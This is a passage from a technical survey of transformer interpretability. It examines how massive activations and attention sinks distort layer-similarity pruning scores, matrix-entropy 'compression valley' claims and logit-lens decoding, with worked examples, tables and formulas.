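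Massive activations distort Block Influence only slightly in long texts. Suppose the ordinary tokens in a 100-token text have a cosine similarity of 0.95 between each layer's input and output, which gives a score of 0.050. If the first token has a spike, the score would be 0.0495 on the plateau and about 0.06 at the layer that writes the spike. In a ten-token text, the same layers would score 0.045 and 0.145. A persistent outlier dimension such as LLaDA's is a bigger problem because it lowers the score at every token.

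Even without outliers, the cosine between neighbouring layers can be high when the update is considerable. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) measures this cosine at the last token of a prompt and classifies late layers with values above 0.95 as "idle". But at a cosine of 0.95, the hidden state has turned by 18 degrees, and an update at right angles to it must be a third of its length to turn it that far. Six such layers in a row, each turning the hidden state in a new direction, would reduce its cosine with the starting point to 0.74. In the skipping experiments described earlier, Csordás and colleagues also found that late layers matter about as much as early ones for the prediction at the current token.

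Pruning experiments allow a more direct check. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computed the average per-token cosine between every pair of layers in five models, then deleted layers without retraining. The paper's method, LoRP, uses the same cosines but groups similar layers and spreads the deletions across the groups. The similarities below are calculated from a score the paper derives from this average cosine, and the perplexities are means over three text collections.

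| Model | Mean similarity of layers | Layers deleted | Original perplexity | After ShortGPT | After LoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 7 of 32 | 8.5 | 67.2 | 42.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 | 7 of 32 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.53 | 11 of 40 | 13.9 | 357.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 7 of 36 | 13.7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |

Qwen3-8B has the most similar layers of the four models, yet deleting seven of them by Block Influence raised its perplexity 19-fold. OLMo-3-7B has less similar layers, but deleting the same number raised its perplexity much less. Yun and colleagues caution that similar layers need not perform the same function. The last column shows that Qwen3-8B had layers that could be deleted with a far smaller increase in perplexity, but ranking layers by Block Influence failed to find them. Yun and colleagues did not test whether outliers distorted the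 ranking.

One reason for such failures may be that cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. In *Prune & Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every layer of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B increases the magnitude of the hidden states, one early layer by more than 70%. Deleting a layer therefore leaves the hidden states too small for the layers that follow, whose updates then change their direction too much. They corrected for this by rescaling the earlier weights, and reassessed the remaining layers after every deletion. When five layers chosen by Block Influence were deleted from LLaMA3-8B, these two changes together lowered the average perplexity from 28.7 to 14.6, compared with 8.5 for the full model. The rescaling therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

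*SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the cosine with a measure of the update's size, either the mean squared update or the mean absolute update. It reports that ShortGPT works tolerably on LLaMA2-7B but fails abruptly on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B once it has deleted a certain number of layers. Squaring makes the score sensitive to outliers, so it should protect the layers that write and cancel massive activations. On LLaMA2-7B with a quarter of its layers deleted, the squared version retained 91.4% of the original performance, compared with 88.7% for the absolute version and 88.5% for ShortGPT.

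These results are weak evidence that outlier-sensitive scores choose better layers. The squared version's lead comes from one of the ten tasks, on which the pruned model scored 60.6 and the full model 37.5. On average over the other nine tasks, ShortGPT scored 44.0, the absolute version 43.5 and the squared version 43.0.

Usama and Jung's pruning results show most directly that similar layers are not interchangeable. They grouped each model's layers by similarity, kept one layer per group until half the layers were gone, and briefly retrained what remained. If the layers in a group did the same work, it would hardly matter which one they kept. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer with the highest Block Influence in each group gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 450.

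## The mid-depth fall in entropy and the three-phase account

Matrix entropy measures how evenly a single layer's hidden states spread over different directions, whereas CKA and cosine similarity compare layers. In many language models, this entropy drops sharply in the early layers, stays low through the middle and rises again near the output. One token with massive activations can produce this curve by itself, even if nothing happens to the other tokens. The drop alone therefore doesn't confirm researchers' interpretation that the middle layers compress the input, discarding detail and keeping what matters.

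### Matrix entropy and the claim of compression

Let $X$ be the hidden-state matrix of one text at one layer, and $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ its singular values, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share of the total of squares is $p_j$, and the matrix entropy is the entropy of these shares:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad S(X) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

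The entropy is 0 if all rows lie along one direction and reaches its maximum, $\ln r$, if $r$ directions have equal shares. For 100 tokens the maximum is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Some papers report the effective rank, $e^{S(X)}$, which converts the entropy into a number of directions, between 1 and 100 for 100 tokens.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of measure, which they called prompt entropy, to every layer. They reported an information bottleneck in the middle layers of autoregressive transformers for both text and images. They also found that intermediate layers often give better inputs for other tasks than the final layer does. The paper's conclusion leaves the cause of the compression to future research, and it lists three other measures, but not prompt entropy, as correlating very well with performance. In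 a 2025 conference talk on the paper, Skean nevertheless advised practitioners to use prompt entropy to find the best layers of autoregressive transformers, and to test layers between 20% and 70% of the depth.

An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found the same advantage of intermediate layers in three small models. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2% in average accuracy on text-embedding tasks. One of the models was Mamba, which has no attention blocks, so intermediate layers can outperform the last one without attention sinks. In Llama3, the paper reported a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. This correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, although the paper described it as strongly negative.

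### How one long row lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single long row must lower the entropy. Let $x_0$ be the row of the BOS token, $M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2$ its squared norm, and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all other rows. With $\theta_i$ as the angle between $x_0$ and row $x_i$, define

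$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

This number lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other rows line up with the BOS row. The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R .$$

The largest squared singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any unit vector gives a lower bound. If $v$ is the direction of the BOS token, $x_0/\lVert x_0\rVert$, the BOS row contributes $M$ and each other row contributes $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The other rows' contributions add up to $\alpha R$, so the lower bound is $M + \alpha R$.

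Three corollaries follow, because the squares of all singular values sum to $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the share of the first direction satisfies

$$p_1 \geq p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

The first squared singular value is at least $(c+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of all the others. The entropy, finally, is highest when the other $r-1$ directions share the remainder equally, which gives

$$S(X) \leq -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

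Suppose a BOS token has norm 100, and each of 99 other tokens has norm 1 and is orthogonal to the BOS token. Then $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 99$ and $\alpha = 0$. The first direction holds at least $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 99.02%, of the total, and the entropy cannot exceed about 0.10 nats out of a possible 4.6.

In this right-angled case the entropy can even be written exactly. If $q = R/(M+R)$ is the share of the ordinary tokens and $Y$ is the matrix without the BOS row, then

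$$S(X) = -(1-q)\ln(1-q) - q\ln q + q\,S(Y).$$

The entropy of the ordinary tokens, $S(Y)$, has weight $q$, which is less than 1% in the example, so these tokens can affect the result very little. The next table shows this for two cases. All 99 ordinary tokens point in the same direction in the middle column, and they are at right angles to one another in the right-hand column.

| Norm of the first token | Entropy if the other 99 are parallel | Entropy if the other 99 are at right angles |
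|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 4.605 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.979 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 300 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The last row has about the same ratio as LLaMA2-7B, where the first token's norm is roughly 3,000 and an ordinary norm might be 10. At that ratio, a complete collapse of the ordinary tokens would lower the measured entropy by only 0.005 nats. A spike could also hide a real collapse or expansion.

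The valley's depth also depends on text length. With a first token of norm 100 and ordinary tokens of norm 1, the entropy cannot exceed 0.01 nats for a text of 10 tokens, but it can reach 0.93 nats for a text of 1,000 tokens. An analyst comparing short and long prompts could therefore conclude that the model compresses short prompts more strongly, although the difference comes only from $R$.

The theorem assumes one massive row, but models such as LLaMA2-7B can have two or more. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that $n$ massive rows would limit the effective rank to about $n$. In practice the limit is probably closer to 1, because the massive rows point in nearly the same direction (see the first section).

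RMSNorm gives all rows about the same length, so the blocks do not receive these lengths. If we normalise every row in the example before computing the entropy, the BOS token holds 1% of the total instead of 99%, and the result is $0.056 + 0.99\,S(Y)$. The valley in the raw stream therefore cannot show that the blocks work on a compressed text.

### Evidence that the spike causes the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed the entropy, the sink rate and the BOS norm at every layer of six models for 7,500 grade-school maths problems. The models had between 410 million and 8 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma and BLOOM families. In each model, the entropy fell and the sink rate rose when the BOS norm increased relative to the norms of the other tokens. This happened at the same layer for every input to a given model. In Pythia 410M, it was layer 5.

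They then put each curve on a common scale and correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Changes in BOS norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and a correlation of 0.58 with changes in sink rate one layer later. The −0.9 mostly reflects large changes at the same few layers, since two curves with one big jump in opposite directions at the same layer will correlate strongly whatever they do elsewhere. It adds little to the theorem, which already requires the entropy to fall if the BOS row becomes long enough.

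In layers 5 to 15 of Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 web texts, the largest squared singular value was almost equal to both the squared norm of the BOS token and the sum of all squared singular values. The upper bound on the entropy nearly matched the measured value, so the entropy curve in those layers is little more than a transformed plot of the BOS norm. The same three curves moved together during training from about step 1,000 onwards.

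Gemma 7B produces the imbalance differently. Its token norms start very high, and the norms of the ordinary tokens then fall while the BOS norm does not. The entropy still falls because the theorem depends on the ratio $M/R$. For GPT-OSS, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report massive activations at the BOS token and sinks that alternate in strength from layer to layer. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' finding, mentioned in the first section, that real tokens in GPT-OSS have neither massive activations nor sinks.

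Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested causation by removing a feed-forward block's contribution to the BOS token only. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this in the first layer alone kept the BOS norm within twice the norm of the other tokens, held the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it drop to 0.02, and reduced the sink rate from 0.85–1.0 to zero. In related Llama models the spike appears in the second layer, so the change probably removed what triggers it. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in more than one step, and the entropy valley disappeared only when the researchers intervened in every layer involved.

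In Pythia 410M, the intervention removed the entropy valley but left the attention sinks in place. Massive activations therefore cannot be the only cause of sinks, although they account for the low entropy in all three models. Similarly, the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained kept their sinks after losing most of their massive activations.

The values for LLaMA3 8B are hard to interpret because the paper labels the curves normalised entropy but also gives the figures in bits. If 0.5 is in bits, one direction must still hold at least 89% of the total after the intervention, and the ordinary tokens would be highly concentrated at every depth. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum entropy, a text of 100 tokens would have an effective rank of about 10. Either way, the curve without the spike shows no comparable fall in the middle layers.

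### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used these findings to build a general account of how processing changes with depth. They divide the network into three phases, with boundaries where the massive activations appear and where they fade.

| Phase | Approximate depth | Attention | Norms | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Spread broadly over many tokens | No massive activations yet | High |
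| Compress | 20–85% | Mostly on the BOS token | BOS token far longer than the rest | Low |
| Refine | 85–100% | Often on the token itself or the one before | Ratio falls from over 1,000 to below 10 | Rises |

In this account, early layers gather context from the whole text. The sinks then stop tokens from exchanging information before their hidden states become too similar, while the middle layers work on a compressed version of the text. In the last phase, the norms even out and the model refines each token for next-word prediction. Some models leave the first phase after a single layer. The norms also start to even out well before the last phase, since the average norm of ordinary tokens begins to rise at 40% to 60% of the depth.

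To connect the phases with performance, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested each layer on next-word prediction and multiple-choice questions. For next-word prediction, they decoded intermediate hidden states with the model's own output matrix, a method called the logit lens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and several models improved most in the last phase. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed almost flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose steeply.

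For the second measure, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's hidden states as input. On the same multiple-choice questions and on a sentence-classification dataset, probe accuracy was highest between 25% and 75% of the depth. They also repeated the experiments of Skean and colleagues on 32 text-embedding tasks with a wider range of larger models. Performance again peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where it was about 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers.

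Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that embedding tasks benefit from compression, while generating text requires the later expansion. The difference between the two kinds of task is real and does not depend on how entropy is measured. The link to compression is weaker, because their compressed phase covers 65% of the network and the best layer would often fall inside it by chance. A probe also receives the hidden states, not their entropy. In the theorem, the low entropy comes from the BOS token, which in these models is the same before every text and so holds no information about the text.

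### The valley without the first token

Most claims in the three-phase account do not depend on whether the entropy calculation includes the BOS row. The spike appears and fades at the layers reported, attention shifts towards the BOS token and later to nearby positions, and probes and predictions peak at different depths. Only the claim that the middle layers compress the text depends on the entropy. The simplest test of that claim is to recompute $S(Y)$ for the ordinary tokens alone at every layer of an unmodified model. Researchers do not seem to have published this test for the models above.

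The intervention in LLaMA3 8B comes close to dropping the BOS token's row from the calculation. With the BOS token at an ordinary length, $S(X)$ mostly measures the other tokens, and it did not fall. Dropping the row would leave the model unchanged, but the intervention also removed the attention sinks, so the ordinary tokens exchanged information differently than they do in the intact model.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found the same valley in 14 models from four families, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Eliasof subtracted the prompt's average hidden state from each token's hidden state before computing the effective rank. The effective rank was lowest at an intermediate layer in 99.97% of about 20,000 cases. Subtracting the average leaves massive activations in place, for the same reason that it leaves dominant tokens in CKA.

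Eliasof also tried a version that gives all rows equal length, and still found an interior minimum in 91.3% of cases. This rules out the BOS token as the cause only if the rows were rescaled before the average was subtracted. In a prompt of 100 tokens with a first token of norm 3,000, the average hidden state has a component of about 30 in the first token's direction. Subtracting the average gives every ordinary token a component of about −30 in that direction, which is three times the token's original norm if that was 10. Rescaling the rows afterwards preserves this shared component. Even if the 99 ordinary tokens were originally all at right angles to one another, the effective rank would be only about 2, compared with about 99 if the rows were rescaled first.

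Without any subtraction or rescaling, Eliasof found an interior minimum in 85.714% of cases. This is exactly 12/14, and all 14 models contributed the same number of prompts, so most likely twelve models had an interior minimum for every prompt and two had one for none. We would expect this pattern more from something fixed in each model, such as massive activations or an outlier dimension, than from a process that responds to the text.

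Rewording the instructions, reordering the answers or replacing one of them did not move the layer with the lowest effective rank in three models tested at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum stayed at the same relative depth, 0.11, for questions in five languages. Eliasof attributes this stability to a shared stage of processing. But a spike at the first token would be equally stable, because its layer and size hardly depend on the text. In this 28-layer model, a relative depth of 0.11 also corresponds to the output of layer 4, which contains the first of the two blocks that write the model's massive activations. This match may be less exact than it looks, because some of Eliasof's experiments sampled only nine depths.

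Another experiment by Eliasof shows that ordinary tokens keep specific information at the supposed bottleneck. It used pairs of prompts that differed in one answer option, with both versions of the option equal in length. The hidden states of the changed option were copied into the original prompt at the layer with the lowest average effective rank. In about 10% of cases, the model switched its preference to the new option. In 70 of 72 comparisons, copying these states raised the preference for the new option reliably more than controls such as copying an unrelated option or adding noise of the same size.

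Damaging the bottleneck directly gave less clear results. When Eliasof kept only the strongest 25% of directions across tokens, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. But the effect on accuracy was larger than that of every random change of equal size in only 2 of 12 settings. In a sweep over neighbouring layers, the intervention that most damaged later hidden states was within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings.

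*Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (Hannan, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applied three similar measures of dimensionality to only the image tokens in Molmo, a model that places them before the text and processes both together. All three measures, one of which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, rose through the middle layers and dropped near the end, the reverse of the valley for all tokens. This shows that the middle layers of a transformer can spread a group of tokens over more directions, but it can't settle the question for text, because image tokens may behave differently from words.

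Intrinsic dimension offers another test that is less sensitive to a few extreme tokens. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe a cloud of points locally, as two suffice for a curved sheet in a large space. The TwoNN estimator, which *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with the distance to its second nearest, $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$. One estimate of the dimension from $N$ points is therefore

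$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

In 20 dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest averages 0.05, so the second neighbour is typically only about 5% farther away than the first. A token with a massive activation is almost equally far from all ordinary tokens, so its logarithm is nearly zero. Among 1,000 points, one such token would raise the dimension estimate by about 0.1%. Copies of the same BOS token from different texts need more care, because their hidden states are identical and so the distance between them is zero.

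*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN to six models of different sizes and families. The intrinsic dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in all of them, although their hidden states have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. In GPT-2 it grew in the early layers and then shrank towards the output. This pattern looks like the opposite of an entropy valley. The two measures can differ because stretching a cloud of points along one direction lowers its entropy, yet describing the cloud locally can still take 20 coordinates.

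Other researchers avoid the first token by choosing data that excludes it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses only the last token of each prompt, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the positions at which the model predicts its next token while solving maths problems. Both compare tokens from different texts, so they measure how much tokens at one kind of position vary across texts, whereas prompt entropy measures how much the tokens within a single text vary.

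Leaving out the BOS row would not correct every distortion, because an outlier dimension with the same large value at every token also lowers the entropy. In the XLNet example from the section on word meaning, the last layer has a value of 180 in one dimension and a standard deviation of 0.77 in the other 767. With these values, one direction would hold 98.6% of the total, and the entropy of 100 tokens could not exceed 0.14 nats, even without any massive row. Removing the spiked rows and then subtracting each dimension's mean would correct this.

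The analyst must also decide which rows to remove. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe sink tokens other than BOS that differ fundamentally from those in earlier studies, which appear at the same layer as the BOS sink and persist through the network. A list of sink tokens compiled at one layer may therefore miss others, so checking the norms at every layer is safer.

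### Lost capacity and embedding quality

Some engineers regard the uniform state of the middle layers as wasted capacity. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose middle layers work on fewer dimensions than the first and last ones. A narrower layer reads and writes only part of the residual stream, and the remaining coordinates bypass it unchanged. The researchers had expected wider middle layers to work better, but narrower ones did better in tests on models with 500 million parameters. In the version they adopted, the narrowest layer sits at 75% of the depth and has 30% of the reference width.

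These models reached a lower loss than models of constant width at every size tested. With 2 billion parameters, the loss was 2.726 compared with 2.751, and fitted curves suggest that the new design needs 22% less computation to reach the same loss. Wu and colleagues also state that the design reduces a collapse of the hidden states in the middle layers. The lower loss is good evidence that middle layers can work with fewer dimensions, but weaker evidence that hidden states collapse in ordinary models, because any measure of collapse that includes the first token will change if the new shape alters the massive activations.

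In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) dispute that low entropy goes with good embeddings. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. Each test item was a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared many words with the first but had a different meaning. A layer succeeded if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer together than either was to the third sentence. They also ran a standard set of embedding tasks at every layer.

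They found the entropy valley at the expected depth, but performance was poor there. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance rose in the early layers, declined around 40% to 60% of the depth and recovered later. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last. Clustering and reranking showed no such decline. These results contradict those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found a peak at 25% to 75% of the depth. No experiment has yet explained the difference, which could come from the models, the tasks or how tokens were combined.

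Part of the decline may be another effect of massive activations. Rizwan and colleagues made sentence vectors by averaging the hidden states of all positions. If the hidden state at the first position has a norm of 3,000, it adds a nearly constant vector of length 30 to the average of 100 tokens, which is more than the other tokens can add together if each has a norm of 10. Vectors taken from the last token would not have this problem. As this explanation predicts, the last-token vectors mostly stagnated or improved slowly in the paraphrase test over the layers where the averaged vectors got worse.

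The result of a third experiment is harder to attribute to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify the current input token from its hidden state. The probes did best in the early layers, worst around mid-depth and somewhat better again later. Since the probes work on each token separately, the first token is only one example among many. Ordinary tokens therefore change in the middle layers, in a way that makes their identity harder to recover with a linear method.

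KaLM, one of the embedding models Rizwan and colleagues studied, lets every token attend to the whole text, including later tokens. It showed a similar mid-depth weakness although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so they conclude that a change in entropy cannot fully explain the weakness. The roughly constant entropy is also consistent with the first section's explanation of how the spike arises, because the first token in KaLM can attend to more than itself. This is an inference, since their entropy results do not separate the first token from the rest.

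### Attention weights and the movement of information

The first and second phases differ mainly in attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure how broadly a head distributes its weights with a mixing score, the average entropy of the rows of its attention table $A$:

$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_{k\le i} A_{i,k}\ln A_{i,k}\Big).$$

The reported attention-entropy scores fall from about 0.7 to 0.75 in the first layers to 0.3 to 0.4 after the massive activations appear. The early values make sense as broad mixing only if each row's entropy is divided by its maximum, so that uniform attention gets a score of 1, but the formula doesn't include this division.

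A second measure adds up the weight that each token receives from all others. If $c_k$ is token $k$'s share of the total, the concentration is

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_k c_k \ln c_k ,$$

which approaches 1 if one token receives nearly everything. Unlike the BOS sink rate, it also detects sinks at other tokens, and it revealed one such head in Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues concede that neither measure separates all the patterns. The mixing score is low for a sink, for a head that attends to its own position and for a head that attends to the previous token.

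Both measures rely on attention weights, which describe how a head divides its attention but not how much it transfers. What token $i$ receives from token $k$ is the weighted value vector, so a better measure of the transfer is its length,

$$\lVert A_{i,k}\, v_k W_O\rVert ,$$

where $v_k$ is the value vector of token $k$ and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed weighting attention by vector norms in this way in 2020. It matters most for sinks such as the BOS token, whose value norms Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe as near zero.

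A calculated example shows how far the two views can differ. The last token of a 64-token text attends to the text through four different heads. The sink's value vector has length 0.05. All other value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For simplicity, $W_O$ preserves lengths. The mixing score in the table covers only the last token's row of attention weights and is divided by its maximum.

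| Head attends to | Mixing score | Length of the vector received from other ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 tokens equally | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| The sink with 70%, all others equally | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| The previous token only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Its own position only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row of the table, the sink receives 70% of the attention weight but contributes only 10% of the summed length of the weighted value vectors. Most of that head's attention therefore transfers very little, and a diagram of the raw weights would greatly overstate the flow from the sink. The head that attends evenly has the highest mixing score, but the previous-token head produces a vector eight times as long, because averaging many unrelated vectors gives a short one, while copying a single vector preserves its length.

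The mixing score is therefore a limited guide to the last phase. In models with rotary position encodings, which encode relative positions by rotating queries and keys, the score stays low to the end. Sinks keep it low in the middle layers, but in the late layers the cause is heads that attend to the token itself or the previous one. Heads that attend to the previous token can transfer a lot of information despite the low score. Only BLOOM 1.7B, which lacks rotary encodings, returned to broad attention in its late layers.

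Sink strength also varies with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 web texts. In Pythia 410M, the two groups differed mostly in the middle and last layers, while early mixing was almost the same. Some heads are thus inactive on some texts and active on others, and an average sink rate cannot show which tokens they attend to when active.

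Information also seems to keep moving between tokens after the sinks appear. Csordás and colleagues found that relative attention updates in LLaMA3.1-70B dropped only around the middle of the network. If sinks stopped nearly all exchange from 20% of the depth, the updates should have dropped at that point.

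## Decoding intermediate layers with the logit lens and tuned lens

The layer-by-layer perplexities in the previous section came from the logit lens, which turns an intermediate hidden state into a prediction of the next word. Unlike matrix entropy or CKA, the lens decodes each token separately, so a spike at the first token cannot distort the predictions at other tokens. But an outlier dimension with large values at every token can distort all of them, and can make a prediction that was complete halfway through the network seem to appear only in the last layers.

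### From a hidden state to a word

After the last layer, a language model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

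A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. Analysts have since used it to estimate where in a model an answer forms. If the final answer first becomes the top prediction at layer 20 of 32, they infer that it forms around that layer.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out what this inference assumes. With $F_i$ as the total update from layer $i$, the final hidden state is

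$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{i>\ell} F_i .$$

The logit lens replaces the sum of the later updates with zero. This does little harm if those updates average roughly zero. If they have a large fixed part, the final normalisation receives a hidden state unlike any it receives in normal operation. Spikes produce such a fixed part, because the late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the same opposite vector every time.

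### One coordinate can flatten the whole prediction

Take a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have magnitude 1 and one has the value 1,000. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 + 1{,}000^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7,$$

compared with 1 if the outlier also had magnitude 1. The final normalisation divides every coordinate by this number, so the other 4,095 coordinates shrink about sixteenfold, and so do their contributions to the logits.

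Suppose these ordinary coordinates give one word a logit lead of 15 over each of the other 31,999 words in the vocabulary, and the outlier adds the same amount to every logit.

| Value of the outlier | Root mean square | Lead of the favoured word | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 9% |
| 300 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 1.0 | 0.008% |

Flattening divides all logits by the same number, which preserves their order and therefore the top word, but distorts that word's probability, the entropy of the prediction and the perplexity. It has an even stronger effect on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two decoded predictions. When the logits are small, this divergence grows roughly with the square of their scale, so shrinking them 15.7-fold reduces it about 245-fold.

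Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula that separates this effect from the direct one. If a hidden state changes from $h$ to $h'$ and $f$ is its root mean square, then

$$\frac{h}{f(h)} - \frac{h'}{f(h')} = \frac{h-h'}{f(h)} + h'\,\frac{f(h')-f(h)}{f(h)\,f(h')} .$$

The first term involves only the coordinates that changed, while the second comes from the new divisor and affects every coordinate. If $h$ contains the 1,000 and $h'$ has a 1 in its place, the second term amounts to 94% of each ordinary coordinate's value in $h'$, although none of those coordinates changed. Chlenski and colleagues found that changes in the divisor had only small effects when they deleted sentences from prompts and compared the last layer's hidden states. Their result has little bearing on middle layers, which may contain an outlier that is gone by the last layer.

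### The outlier's own push towards certain words

After normalisation, the outlier in the example has a value of about 64. The output matrix multiplies this value by one weight per word and adds each result to that word's logit. If the weights for all dimensions have similar sizes and random signs, the outlier causes 15.6 times as much variation among the logits as the other 4,095 coordinates combined. Unlike flattening, this changes the ranking of the words, and the top words in every text are then those with the largest weights for the outlier's dimension.

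The push disappears if the final normalisation has a small learned gain for the outlier dimension, or if the output matrix gives that dimension nearly the same weight for every word, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. But training adjusts the gain and the weights only for final hidden states. If late blocks always cancel the outlier first, suppressing it in the output matrix does little to lower the training loss.

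Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the representations of tokens that draw attention from many others lie largely in directions that the output matrix suppresses. Cancedda divides the singular vectors of the model's vocabulary matrices into bands, from the largest singular values to the smallest. A component of length $c$ along a direction with singular value $s$ changes the logits by a vector of length $sc$, so components in the last band barely affect the logit lens's output. Cancedda calls these components dark signals and found that attention sinks depend on them. To preserve the sinks, the paper also tests filters on LLaMA2-13B that remove middle bands but keep the last one.

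A spike in these directions would contribute little to the logits. If the output matrix shrank the spike's direction a hundredfold relative to a typical one, the spike's contribution would fall from 15.6 times that of the ordinary coordinates to about 0.16 times. The flattening would remain, because the model normalises before it applies the output matrix. At such a sink token, we would expect the logit lens to return a nearly even distribution over the vocabulary rather than confident wrong predictions.

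### When cancellation looks like a late decision

Suppose the favoured word in the example already has its lead at layer 10 of a 32-layer model, and the outlier stays at 1,000 until layer 31 cancels it. The logit lens would give the word a probability of 0.008% up to layer 30 and 99% from layer 31 on. An analyst would conclude that the prediction forms at the end, although the coordinates that favour the word have not changed since layer 10. If the outlier also raises the logits of other words, the top word changes at layer 31 too.

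This matters more when more tokens have the outlier. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token, whose prediction is rarely of interest. If the lens spreads that token's prediction evenly over 32,000 words, its loss is 10.4 nats. In a text of 100 tokens, this adds at most 0.10 to the mean loss and 11% to the perplexity. The increase could be larger if the lens strongly favours wrong words, because the loss has no upper limit. The distortion is far more serious for a dimension such as 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is large at most tokens.

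For models where the plain lens failed, such as GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist proposed keeping the last layer and decoding $h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)$, where $F_L$ is that layer's update. This might restore the cancellation at the first token in a model like LLaMA3-8B, whose last block cancels the spike, but it would not be enough in Qwen2.5-14B, which spreads the cancellation over four layers. Belrose and colleagues describe the extension as only partly successful on GPT-Neo, and their example still shows no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

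### Bias and drift between layers

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens is biased towards certain words regardless of context. They averaged each word's probability over many texts, for both the lens and the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

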